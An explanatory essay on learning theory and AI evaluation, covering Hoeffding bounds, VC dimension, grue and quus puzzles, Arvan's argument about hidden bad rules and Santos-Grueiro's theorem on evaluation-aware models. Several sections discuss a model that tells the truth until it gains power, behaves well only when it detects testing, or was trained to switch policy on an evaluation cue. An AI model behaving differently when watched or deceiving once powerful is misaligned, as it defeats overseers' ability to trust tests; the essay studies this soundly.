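# Can a finite sample pin down what a large neural network has learned?

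## Functions, samples and three meanings of "pinning down"

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It computes the output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters. Developers usually start them at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match a collection of examples. Large networks have billions of parameters, and the same network can compute an enormous number of different functions depending on their values. Any finite collection of examples or tests agrees with many of those functions.

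Some writers conclude that no amount of testing can show how a trained network will behave on untried inputs. Learning theorists, who study mathematically how well a rule inferred from examples applies to new cases, reply that training strongly favours some functions over others, and that several of their guarantees hold however many functions the network could have computed. The two sides disagree partly because "knowing what a network has learned" can mean several things, and a modest sample is enough for some of them but far too small for others.

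### A network as a function

A mathematical function assigns one output to every possible input. A network computes one such function once training has ended and its parameters are fixed. A language model that picks its words partly at random also fits this description, because its function assigns each text a list of probabilities for the next word.

In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) write the function with parameters θ as f_θ and collect the functions for all permitted values of θ into one set, the *function class*. The *learned function* is the member of the class that a trained network computes. The class depends only on the network's design, while the learned function also depends on the data, the training procedure and the random starting values. So we can't tell which function training has found just from knowing that the class contains badly behaved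 ones.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple example of the difference. A polynomial with very many terms can pass through a row of points on a straight line in countless ways, most of which swing far from the line between the points. If the fitting procedure penalises the higher-order terms, it will still return the straight line. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit equally well.

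The function also differs from the machinery that computes it. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer, by the researchers' criterion, had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The dispute about finite samples is mostly about the function, meaning which outputs go with which inputs.

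### Samples, tests and errors

A *distribution* assigns a probability to every possible input. For a spam filter, it might describe the email that reaches one company over a year. A *training sample* is the set of examples, inputs paired with correct outputs, that the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters. A *held-out test* uses examples that played no part in training the model or in choosing it over other models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this split of the data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

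The *expected error* of a function is the probability that it gives a wrong output on a new input from the distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls it the true error and points out that nobody can observe it, because nobody knows the distribution. We can instead observe the measured error, which is the share of wrong answers in a sample. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the expected error and the error on the training data. If a spam filter misjudges 1 per cent of its training emails and 4 per cent of new ones, its gap is three percentage points. A filter that memorised its training emails and tossed a coin for all others would have a training error of zero and an expected error near 50 per cent.

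### A toy case with 128 inputs

Real networks have far too many possible inputs to list, so it helps to start with a case small enough to count. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits (zeros or ones) and return yes or no. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function gives one of two answers for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3×10³⁸. The network in their study, with ten layers of 40 units, can represent every one of them, so its function class is the set of all such functions.

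Suppose someone reveals the correct answers for some of the inputs. The *consistent set* is the set of functions in the class that agree with every answer revealed so far. Its older name in learning theory is the version space. Each new input with its answer cuts the set in half.

| Different inputs seen | Functions that still fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2¹²⁸, about 3×10³⁸ |
| 64 | 2⁶⁴, about 2×10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 2²⁸, about 270 million |
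| 127 | 2 |
| 128 | 1 |

After 64 of the 128 possible inputs have been seen, about twenty billion billion functions still fit the data. One of them is right on all of the other 64 inputs, one is wrong on all of them, and about 97 per cent are wrong on between 24 and 40. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would therefore do no better than chance on new inputs, as Mingard and colleagues note, but the networks they trained did not pick at random and did much better on simple targets.

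The same count applies to an auditor who tests a finished network without knowing what is inside. After the auditor records the network's outputs on 64 different inputs, there are again 2⁶⁴ functions that the network might be computing.

### What "pinning down" may mean

At least three different achievements go under this name:

- Exact identification, which means knowing the function's output on every possible input.
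- A bound on average error, which means knowing, with a stated confidence, that the expected error on a stated distribution lies below some figure.
- A bound on rare or worst-case failures, which means knowing that a serious failure is extremely improbable, or that no input at all produces one.

In the toy case, identifying the function exactly takes all 128 inputs, because the class contains every function and the output on one input gives no information about the output on any other. A narrower class needs fewer observations. For instance, two points determine a straight line, because only one line passes through both.

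Whether a finite sample can determine the function of a neural network with continuous inputs depends on the network's components. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if a network is built from analytic components (very smooth ones, such as the tanh curve) and has q parameters, then its outputs on almost any 2q+1 inputs determine the function everywhere. For a network with a billion parameters, this means two billion and one tests, with outputs known to unlimited precision. For networks built from ReLU units, a common component that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, they prove that no finite number of tests is enough for every network in the class. However close together the test points are, three hidden neurons can produce a small peak between two of them and zero everywhere else, so every test returns zero despite the peak.

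The same paper contains a weaker result that does hold for ReLU networks of a given size. With enough random tests, any network of that size that agrees with the target on all of them is, with high probability, also close to it on average. Narrow peaks can prevent exact identification, but they barely change the average difference if they lie where inputs seldom fall.

The toy case shows the same thing in whole numbers. Suppose a developer hands over a finished network and an examiner has the answer key. The examiner tests the network on 64 inputs, each chosen by rolling a fair 128-sided die, and finds no mistakes. If the network were wrong on six or more of the 128 inputs, the chance of finding no mistakes would be at most (122/128)⁶⁴, or about 4.6 per cent. The examiner can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the network is wrong on at most five inputs, which is an expected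 error below 4 per cent.

Yet the examiner is still far from knowing the function. Because some rolls repeat, 64 rolls cover only about 50 different inputs, and roughly 2⁷⁷ functions agree with everything the examiner saw. More than twenty million of these are wrong on at most five inputs.

The examiner can be confident in the network even though nearly all of those 2⁷⁷ functions are wrong on about half of the inputs that the die missed. The network was already complete before the first roll. If it were one of the bad functions, all 64 rolls would have had to land on inputs it gets right, which is very improbable for a function with so many errors.

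Rare failures are harder to detect by sampling. Suppose a network is wrong on exactly one of the 128 inputs. Its expected error is only 0.8 per cent, but 64 rolls of the die have about a 61 per cent chance of missing the bad input, and it takes 382 rolls to catch it with 95 per cent probability. If that input is the command that opens a valve in a chemical plant, the failure could be serious despite the low average error, and an attacker who knows the input can supply it. A low average error limits how often failures happen on the stated distribution, but not how bad they are or what a person can cause by choosing inputs deliberately.

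### Hoeffding's inequality

The examiner's calculation assumed a perfect score. For the usual situation, in which a network makes some mistakes, the standard tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of any independent quantities that stay within fixed limits. To apply it to a test, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of n such scores is the measured error rate, and the probability that it misses the expected error by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the form that Langford states for classifiers. For one function that someone has fixed before drawing the data, with probability at least 1−δ,

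|measured error − expected error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 test inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network errs on 3 per cent of such a test, its expected error is below 4.4 per cent, unless the sample was misleading, which happens in at most one draw in twenty. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it is 13.6 points at 100 inputs and 0.14 points at a million.

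The formula also gives a somewhat wider margin than necessary. Langford considers a rule that makes 38 mistakes in 100. At 90 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's margin puts the expected error between 26 and 50 per cent, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a run of coin tosses) narrows this to between 30 and 47 per cent.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the size of the function class, so it gives the same 1.4 points for a seven-bit toy example and a network with a trillion parameters.

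The inequality applies only if the function was chosen before the sample was drawn. Training breaks this condition because it picks the function to suit the training sample. In the toy case, suppose a function is right on all 64 training inputs and wrong on all the others. Its training error is zero, but its expected error, with all inputs equally likely, is 50 per cent. Applied to the training sample, the inequality would give a maximum gap of 17 points. A guarantee based on the training error therefore has to account for the other functions the procedure might have picked. A held-out test avoids this problem, as long as its results did not influence the choice of model.

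The examples must also be drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Langford calls independence the one assumption in his account that nobody can verify. In his example of weather forecasting, it holds approximately for days that are far apart. Dependence can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. If a test of 10,000 questions consists of 100 questions worded 100 ways each, and the wording never affects whether a model succeeds, the test contains only 100 independent results and the margin is again 13.6 points.

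*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators of language models often treat as one: accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark, and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark might have been drawn from. NIST evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark itself but not across the wider population.

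A larger sample does not help if the sampling method never draws some of the inputs. Suppose a tester of the seven-bit network draws only inputs that begin with a zero. A million draws will settle the function on those 64 inputs and leave 2⁶⁴ candidates for the rest. Even if the network answered every sampled input correctly, its expected error over all 128 equally likely inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. *Beyond Local Accuracy (2026)*, a paper on tests of reasoning in language models, states this as a theorem. Observations on a given set of inputs determine a property of a model only if any two candidate models that differ in the property also give different outputs for at least one input in that set. If some pair does not, only a wider range of inputs can settle the property.

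## The argument that finite tests cannot show what a model has learned

A tester who never draws an input beginning with a one learns nothing about the seven-bit network's behavior on half of its inputs. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion essay for Scientific American, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that everyone who tests a large language model is in much the same position. The essay summarizes his longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He worries about the untested inputs a model would receive if it controlled power stations or weapons. No language model has held such power, so no test has shown how one would use it.

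His argument has five steps:

1. People can give a language model an "uncountably large" number of prompts and can place it in an uncountably large number of situations.
2. To ensure that a model's behaviour fits human values, researchers need to know how it is likely to behave in all of them.
3. Whatever evidence researchers collect, from the model's answers or from its inner workings, comes from a tiny part of these situations.
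4. For every good rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many bad rules fit it equally well.
5. So no research can show that a model has learned the good rule before the situation arises in which a bad rule would do its damage.

Arvan illustrates the fourth step with a pair of rules. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and after that to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Models following the two rules would give the same answers until then. The date has since passed, but the argument works with any later date.

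In the longer paper, Arvan makes the stronger claim that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned (to have learned a bad rule) than aligned, however much evidence has come in. His reason is that bad rules vastly outnumber good ones. He concludes that society can get acceptable behaviour from language models only as it does from people, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad.

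### Two older puzzles: grue and quus

Arvan takes the pair of rules from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined so far was green, and pick some future time t. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald dug up after t will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is true.

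All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour, if the ones people happen to examine early are green and the rest are blue. Similarly, a model could follow Arvan's second rule without changing at midnight. It would compute one function throughout, and that function would treat some inputs differently from others.

Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. He defined a partner word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Which of the two rules looks simpler therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman proposed preferring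 the words that people have used in successful predictions before.

Networks differ from emeralds here because a network's arithmetic operations, their arrangement and its training procedure make some functions easier to learn than others. For example, a network that tells the truth only until a certain date has to compute whether that date has passed, while a network that always tells the truth does not. Researchers can measure how readily training produces each kind of function, so they don't have to settle the matter by comparing definitions.

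Predictions of the "grue" type do sometimes come true. Chemists long thought that xenon never reacts, but on 23 March 1962 Neil Bartlett mixed it with platinum hexafluoride, and it reacted. The odd generalisation "xenon is inert until 23 March 1962 and reactive from then on" fitted all the earlier experiments and predicted this one correctly. But xenon reacted because Bartlett tried a substance that nobody had tried with it before, not because of the date. The same mixture would have reacted a century earlier. The risk for testers therefore lies in untried conditions, and the date in Arvan's example is best read as a stand-in for one.

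The second puzzle comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a "bizarre" sceptic who questions a person who has so far added only numbers below 57. The sceptic asks why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. Every sum the person has done fits plus, but it also fits quus, a function that matches plus for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for 68 + 57. The person may reply that the new sum calls for the same function as the old ones. Kripke responds, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?", since the past supplied only a finite number of examples.

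The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes Kripke's sceptical argument as directed against a certain conception of meaning and understanding, which is a narrower target than prediction. The sceptic doubts that any fact about a person, known or unknown, makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". A trained network leaves less room for that doubt. Once its parameters are fixed, it has a definite output for "68 + 57", whether or not anyone has tried it, and a tester can find that output by running the network.

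Some of Kripke's puzzle carries over. If a network returns 5 for this sum, one observer may say that it adds badly and another that it computes quus correctly, and both descriptions fit the same outputs. Descriptions of a model's goals can be ambiguous in the same way. A model that misleads people in rare situations may be pursuing a truthful goal badly or a deceptive goal well, and even a complete list of its outputs might not show which. For many safety purposes this doesn't matter, because the harm comes from the outputs.

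Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus problem to language models. They consider the objection that training gives a model a disposition to respond in certain ways, and that a disposition covers new cases as well as old ones. They reply that a tester still has to ask whether the model has a plus or a quus disposition. Statistical evidence supports predictions for new inputs only if those inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, and the sceptic can ask what justifies that assumption.

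Barman and colleagues also tested networks trained to add numbers of up to a certain length. The networks were nearly perfect on sums within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They then examined six methods from the literature for steering networks towards the general rule. Many of these extended the range of correct sums, some by a good deal, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. So networks can learn a function that, like quus, agrees with addition over the familiar range and departs from it outside. In this case, though, the testers discovered the departure by setting longer sums.

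### How many prompts there are

Arvan's first step contains a mathematical error. In mathematics, a set is uncountable if no list, even an infinite one, can include all its members. The real numbers are an example. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it reads only a limited number of them at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000, the number of full-length prompts is

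50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Shorter prompts add almost nothing to the total. With room for a million tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 4.7 million digits, but it is still finite. Even if prompts could have any finite length, one could list them all by length and then alphabetically, so the set would be countable.

Arvan might answer that situations are uncountable even if prompts are not. But a situation affects a model's output only through the input. If two situations produce the same input, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies in both. Images and sounds also reach it as finite strings of numbers. So the number of functions from prompts to replies of limited length is also finite, though enormous.

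Correcting the error does little to weaken the argument. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4×10²⁶, or one in every 10⁴⁶⁷² possible prompts. Researchers therefore can't test every prompt, which is all Arvan's third step requires.

However, testing only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs matters less than it seems to, because the margin in Hoeffding's inequality depends on the number of test inputs, not the number of possible ones. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need to question a fixed share of the population. Arvan is concerned with very rare failures and with inputs that the sampling method never draws. That concern would still apply if there were only a few thousand possible prompts and testers could never reach one of them.

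Arvan compares language models to chess, where the number of possible games far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But a short rulebook defines which moves are legal in every game, and a programmer can check that a program follows the rulebook without playing them all. People can therefore fully understand a rule that covers a huge number of cases. The difficulty with language models is that nobody wrote down the rule they follow.

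### What researchers need to know

Arvan's second step sets a high standard by requiring knowledge of how a model is likely to behave in an unlimited range of future conditions. Engineers seldom know this about anything they build. The designer of a bridge does not know how it will vibrate under every possible arrangement of lorries. The designer needs to know that no permitted load will bring it down, and many patterns of vibration are compatible with that.

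An enormous number of functions might be safe in the respect that matters. For example, two models that phrase a recipe differently compute different functions, but no one needs to know which of the two a developer has trained. To show that a model is safe, researchers have to rule out the dangerous functions, but they don't have to determine which of the safe ones it computes. This is easier than identifying the function exactly, though it remains hard if a dangerous function differs from a safe one only on inputs nobody has tested.

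### A function without a clock

Arvan's example depends on a date, but his essay does not discuss how the model would detect that midnight has come. A network with fixed parameters has no clock, so it can get the date only from its input, such as a line of text giving today's date or the result of a web search.

A tester can therefore write a false date into the prompt. If the model begins to lie, the tester has told the two rules apart before any harm is done. So Arvan's claim that no research can separate them in advance is too strong. It holds only for research that never supplies the inputs on which the rules differ.

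A narrower version of the bad rule could pass this test. Suppose the model lies only when its input contains convincing evidence that it controls a country's power grid, such as years of consistent records and live responses from thousands of machines. A tester would have to forge this evidence well enough for the model to treat it as real. An exact copy of the real input would produce the same behaviour, because a function gives the same output for the same input. But in practice forgeries differ from the real thing, and a rule that depends on the difference can pass the test.

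Arvan also warns that a model may learn a bad rule after the tests are over. This can happen if the developer continues to train the model. But further training produces a new function that the earlier tests did not cover, so the remedy is to test again after each round of training.

### Gravity, bridges and people

If the last step of Arvan's argument were sound, it would apply to much more than language models. Every fall that anyone has observed fits the hypothesis that gravity always acts, but it also fits the hypotheses that gravity will stop in 2027, in 2028 and so on. If the mere existence of such rival hypotheses prevented knowledge, nobody could know anything about the future, so the argument would give no special reason to worry about AI.

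A defender of Arvan can reply that physicists have good reason to expect nature to follow simple laws that hold at all times, but nobody has a comparable record to support the same assumption about language models. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the outputs score well, and the resulting model may follow rules with conditions that no developer intended. A model that behaves well only when someone is checking can earn the same score as one that always behaves well.

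Some evidence supports this reply. Addition is one of the simplest rules, yet the networks that Barman and colleagues tested failed to learn it beyond the lengths they were trained on. But the reply also changes the argument, which Arvan presented as a proof that no evidence could overcome. The argument now depends on what training tends to produce, and experiments can test that. They might show that training reliably finds functions that extend in the intended way for some tasks but not for others.

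Engineers have also found ways to check systems without sampling when there are too many inputs to test. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to try. In 1994, a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. The company afterwards turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically, from a circuit's design, that it gives the right answer for every input. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the right answer, which division has. Nobody has written an exact definition of telling humans the truth, which is one reason the method does not transfer easily to language models.

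Arvan accepts the comparison with people, which creates another problem for his argument. He recommends policing and deterrence for language models, arguing that they work for human beings. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the rule "punishment deters until some future date" as well as it fits "punishment deters". If rival rules like this make test results worthless, they also make the record of policing worthless.

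Policing has one advantage over a test before release, because it continues while the model is in use. Barman and colleagues describe Kripke's own answer to the quus problem, in which a community keeps correcting its members. Other speakers will correct someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57. A model under test, they note, faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases. Policing a model in use supplies evidence from conditions that no tester foresaw, but it does not help much against a first failure that nobody can reverse, which is the failure Arvan fears most.

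### From "equally consistent" to "probably misaligned"

The claim in Arvan's longer paper that misalignment is always far more probable needs a further step, from the number of bad rules to their probability. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For two hypotheses A and B about a model,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the same test results, the first factor on the right is 1, so the tests do not change the ratio of the two rules' probabilities. The tests therefore give no reason to move towards the bad rule.

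A developer might start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is always truthful, a 40 per cent chance that it lies often enough for the tests to catch it, and a 10 per cent chance that it lies only after gaining power. If the model passes every test, the developer can rule out the second possibility, and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion, to 83 and 17 per cent. The odds between those two remain five to one. The developer has still learned a good deal, because the probability that the model is always truthful has risen from 50 to 83 per cent.

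These starting figures are invented. Someone more pessimistic might begin with 10 per cent for the truthful model and 50 per cent for the hidden liar, and would then reach a pessimistic result. But that result would come from the starting figures, which need their own justification.

Even if infinitely many bad rules fit the tests, that does not determine the probability that the model learned one of them. Suppose the developer lists the possible dates on which a model might begin to lie and gives the first a probability of 5 per cent, the second 2.5 per cent, the third 1.25 per cent and so on. The probabilities add up to 10 per cent, although the list never ends. The developer cannot give every date on an endless list the same probability, because the total would be infinite if that probability were above zero and zero if it were zero.

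*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay on a different argument about AI risk, gives a simple example of the mistake. The number of children a stranger has is a whole number that fits into 32 bits. Almost all such numbers exceed a million, but that doesn't make it likely that the stranger has more than a million children.

### Santos-Grueiro's formal version

In February 2026, Igor Santos-Grueiro published *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, which gives a version of the argument that relies on neither infinity nor the claim about probability. The paper treats testing a model as a problem of identifiability. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if different values always lead to different distributions of data. If two values lead to the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

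He builds the result from a few definitions. An interaction history is a finite record of alternating moves, in which the evaluator supplies an observation and the model responds with an action. An evaluation regime, E, is a testing procedure that can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would act in every possible history, whether or not the tests can produce it. Its policy, π_θ(a | h, z), gives the probability that the model takes action a after history h when it also has side information z.

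The side information sets this work apart from older results on identifiability. It might be the wording of the instructions, the format of the questions or anything else that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on this information. The term covers even a model that has merely picked up a habit tied to the format of test questions, so it doesn't imply consciousness or an intention to deceive.

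Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give the same probability to every set of results that the tests could produce. The theorem then has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies can depend on z.
- There are two different hypotheses whose policies agree on H_E and differ elsewhere.

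It follows that no behavioural test belonging to E can tell these two hypotheses apart, and so none can single out the true one.

The proof takes a few lines. For a history h_t with t turns, the probability that it occurs in the tests is

P_θ(h_t) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz,

where the product runs over the turns i = 1 to t. The factors P(o_i | h_{i−1}) describe the evaluator's moves and do not depend on the hypothesis. The factors π_θ describe the model's moves, and by assumption they are the same for both hypotheses throughout the tests. Equal factors give equal products, and averaging over z keeps them equal. Every history is therefore equally probable under the two hypotheses, and so is every score or summary that an evaluator computes from the histories.

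Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Visible guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the tests, but only half of the time in use. One agent avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe route when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
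|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when guardrails are plentiful | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The tests failed to separate the two agents because of which layouts the evaluator chose, and another million runs with guardrails would not have helped. Ten layouts drawn from ordinary use would almost certainly have been enough, since the second agent would have had about one chance in 740 of passing them all.

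Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Suppose the two settings are equally likely beforehand. Let I be the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. Then V ≤ √(2I).

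If tests and use look exactly alike, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both. If some sign always reveals which setting the model is in, I is about 0.69 and the formula allows any difference at all. At I = 0.005, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. To keep the difference below one in a million, an evaluator would have to reduce I below 5×10⁻¹³, which is extremely demanding because tests would have to be almost indistinguishable from use. The bound is therefore more useful for common misbehaviour than for rare disasters.

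### How much the assumptions contain

Santos-Grueiro objects to using a model's performance within the range a benchmark covers to infer how the model behaves everywhere. He does not regard the theorem as a universal impossibility result. He says that benchmarks are valid measures of performance within the range they cover, that behavioural tests remain indispensable for assessing what a model can do and for weeding out incompetent systems, and that good behaviour in a test does not imply deception.

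Even so, the conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks and differ only somewhere else, the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The proof does not depend on a policy responding to signs of testing, so it would also hold for two policies that ignore such signs. It would hold for an infinite set of tested histories too, as long as the set leaves some histories out. The theorem in *Beyond Local Accuracy* makes much the same point.

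The claim that such a pair exists therefore needs defending. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the space of hypotheses is rich enough to contain one, which he says is typical of large language models. He adds that a severely restricted space could make the true hypothesis identifiable. The seven-bit class, which contains every function, is a rich space, and the class of straight lines is a restricted one.

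Whether the assumption holds for a real model depends on which functions the space includes. If it includes every function the network could represent, the assumption is very plausible, and an evaluator learns little new from the theorem. If it includes only functions that a given training procedure might realistically produce, the assumption becomes a substantial claim about training, which the theorem takes as given and so can't establish.

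Requiring a unique answer also makes the result weaker than it may sound. Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verified only if no other hypothesis in the space gives the same test results. An evaluator therefore cannot verify a model if another model in the space differs from it only by one comma in one untested conversation. The theorem matters to safety only if one of the two models is safe and the other is dangerous.

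Santos-Grueiro anticipates the objection that training favours simple functions and would therefore avoid a rule with a hidden condition. To test this, he trained a small open language model to follow one harmless policy when its instructions contained an explicit sign of evaluation and another when they did not. The model did this perfectly on new prompts. He concludes that inductive bias alone does not make a model's policy identifiable in practice.

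The demonstration shows that a language model can represent such a switch and that ordinary training methods can install one. But the training examples contained the switch, so any function that fitted them had to treat the two kinds of instruction differently. Even a learner with a strong preference for simplicity would have learned the condition. The experiment does not show how often training produces a hidden condition when the examples do not require one. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the sign while keeping its meaning, the model usually failed to follow the intended policy, which suggests it had learned to respond to particular wording more than to the general idea of being evaluated.

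## How many functions a network can represent, and what the number proves

Santos-Grueiro's theorem requires a hypothesis space rich enough to contain two models that the tests cannot tell apart. Simple counting gives a first idea of how rich a real network's function class is.

If a computer stores each parameter in b bits, each parameter has 2^b possible values. N parameters then have 2^(bN) possible combinations, so the network can compute at most that many functions. Different combinations often compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. For a language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the limit is 2^(1.28×10¹¹), a number with about 38.5 billion digits.

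The model can still represent only a vanishingly small share of all functions on prompts. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so there are 2^(10⁴⁶⁹⁹) ways to assign a yes or no to every prompt. That exponent has 4,700 digits, while the exponent in the limit on how many functions the model can represent has 12.

The seven-bit network could compute every function on its 128 inputs, which is why its output on one input gave no information about the others. For any 128 billion and one prompts, however, there are more patterns of yes and no answers than settings of the language model's parameters, so the model can't produce some of those patterns, though we can't identify which ones from the count.

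### A guarantee that follows from the count

Suppose a class H contains |H| functions, and a learner returns one that fits all of its m training examples, drawn independently from some distribution. Three steps lead to a guarantee:

1. A function with expected error above ε is right on one random example with probability below 1−ε. It is right on all m with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
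2. H contains at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This probability is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that every function consistent with them has an expected error of at most ε. This guarantee holds however the learner chooses among those functions, even if it always picks the worst one.

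The examiner with the 128-sided die wanted to rule out six or more wrong inputs with 95 per cent confidence, so ε was 6/128 and δ was 0.05. With only one function to judge, |H| was 1, and the formula gives 64 rolls, the number the examiner used. For a learner that may return any of the 2¹²⁸ functions, the formula gives 1,957 rolls. But about 1,000 rolls are enough to show all 128 inputs with 95 per cent probability, so by the time the guarantee applies to a class that contains every function, there are almost certainly no unseen inputs left to predict.

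For the model with 8 billion parameters, ln|H| is about 8.9×10¹⁰. With ε = 0.01, the formula requires about nine trillion independent examples. Raising the confidence level by lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a billion adds fewer than 2,000 examples, and doubling the number of functions adds only 69. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, so it has only 13 digits even though the number of functions has 38.5 billion.

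Even with nine trillion examples, the functions that fit them all may be wrong on up to 1 per cent of inputs. They could include a rule that fails only in conditions rarer than that.

### Why tokens are not independent examples

Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3, one version of which has 8 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so this seems to amount to 15 trillion examples, well over nine.

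But the derivation multiplied probabilities, which is valid only for independent examples. Tokens from one document aren't independent, because they share a subject, a writer and often whole phrases. A model that recognises the opening of a famous speech will get hundreds of the following tokens right for the same reason. If documents are independent and average 1,000 tokens, and each counts as one example, the 15 trillion tokens amount to 15 billion examples, about a six-hundredth of the requirement. Since websites copy from one another, documents aren't fully independent either.

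Nor does a language model fit its data perfectly, because a text can usually continue in more than one way. For learners that make some mistakes, we can combine Hoeffding's inequality with step 2 above. With probability at least 1−δ, for all functions in H at once,

|measured error − expected error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 15 trillion independent examples, the margin for the 8-billion-parameter model would be 5.4 percentage points. With 15 billion, it would be 172 points, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 100%. Learning theorists call a guarantee *vacuous* if random guessing would also satisfy it. Other bounds weight the functions instead of counting them, and Wilson notes that theorists have adapted these to allow for dependence between tokens.

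### Capacity

Counting the functions in a class doesn't account for how similar they are. The count is also usually infinite if parameters can take any real value. Theorists therefore measure a class's *capacity*, which is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels.

The oldest such measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, a class might contain every function that labels temperatures above some cut-off "yes" and all others "no". This class has infinitely many functions because there are infinitely many cut-offs, but its VC dimension is 1. It can give a single temperature either label, but no function in it labels the lower of two temperatures "yes" and the higher "no". The class can label 1,000 different temperatures in only 1,001 of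 the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways.

If the true rule is itself a cut-off, about 370 random examples are enough to give 95 per cent confidence that every cut-off that fits them has an expected error below 1 per cent. Infinitely many cut-offs still fit. So the fourth step of Arvan's argument, that infinitely many rules agree with the evidence, can be true even when the evidence almost completely determines the average error.

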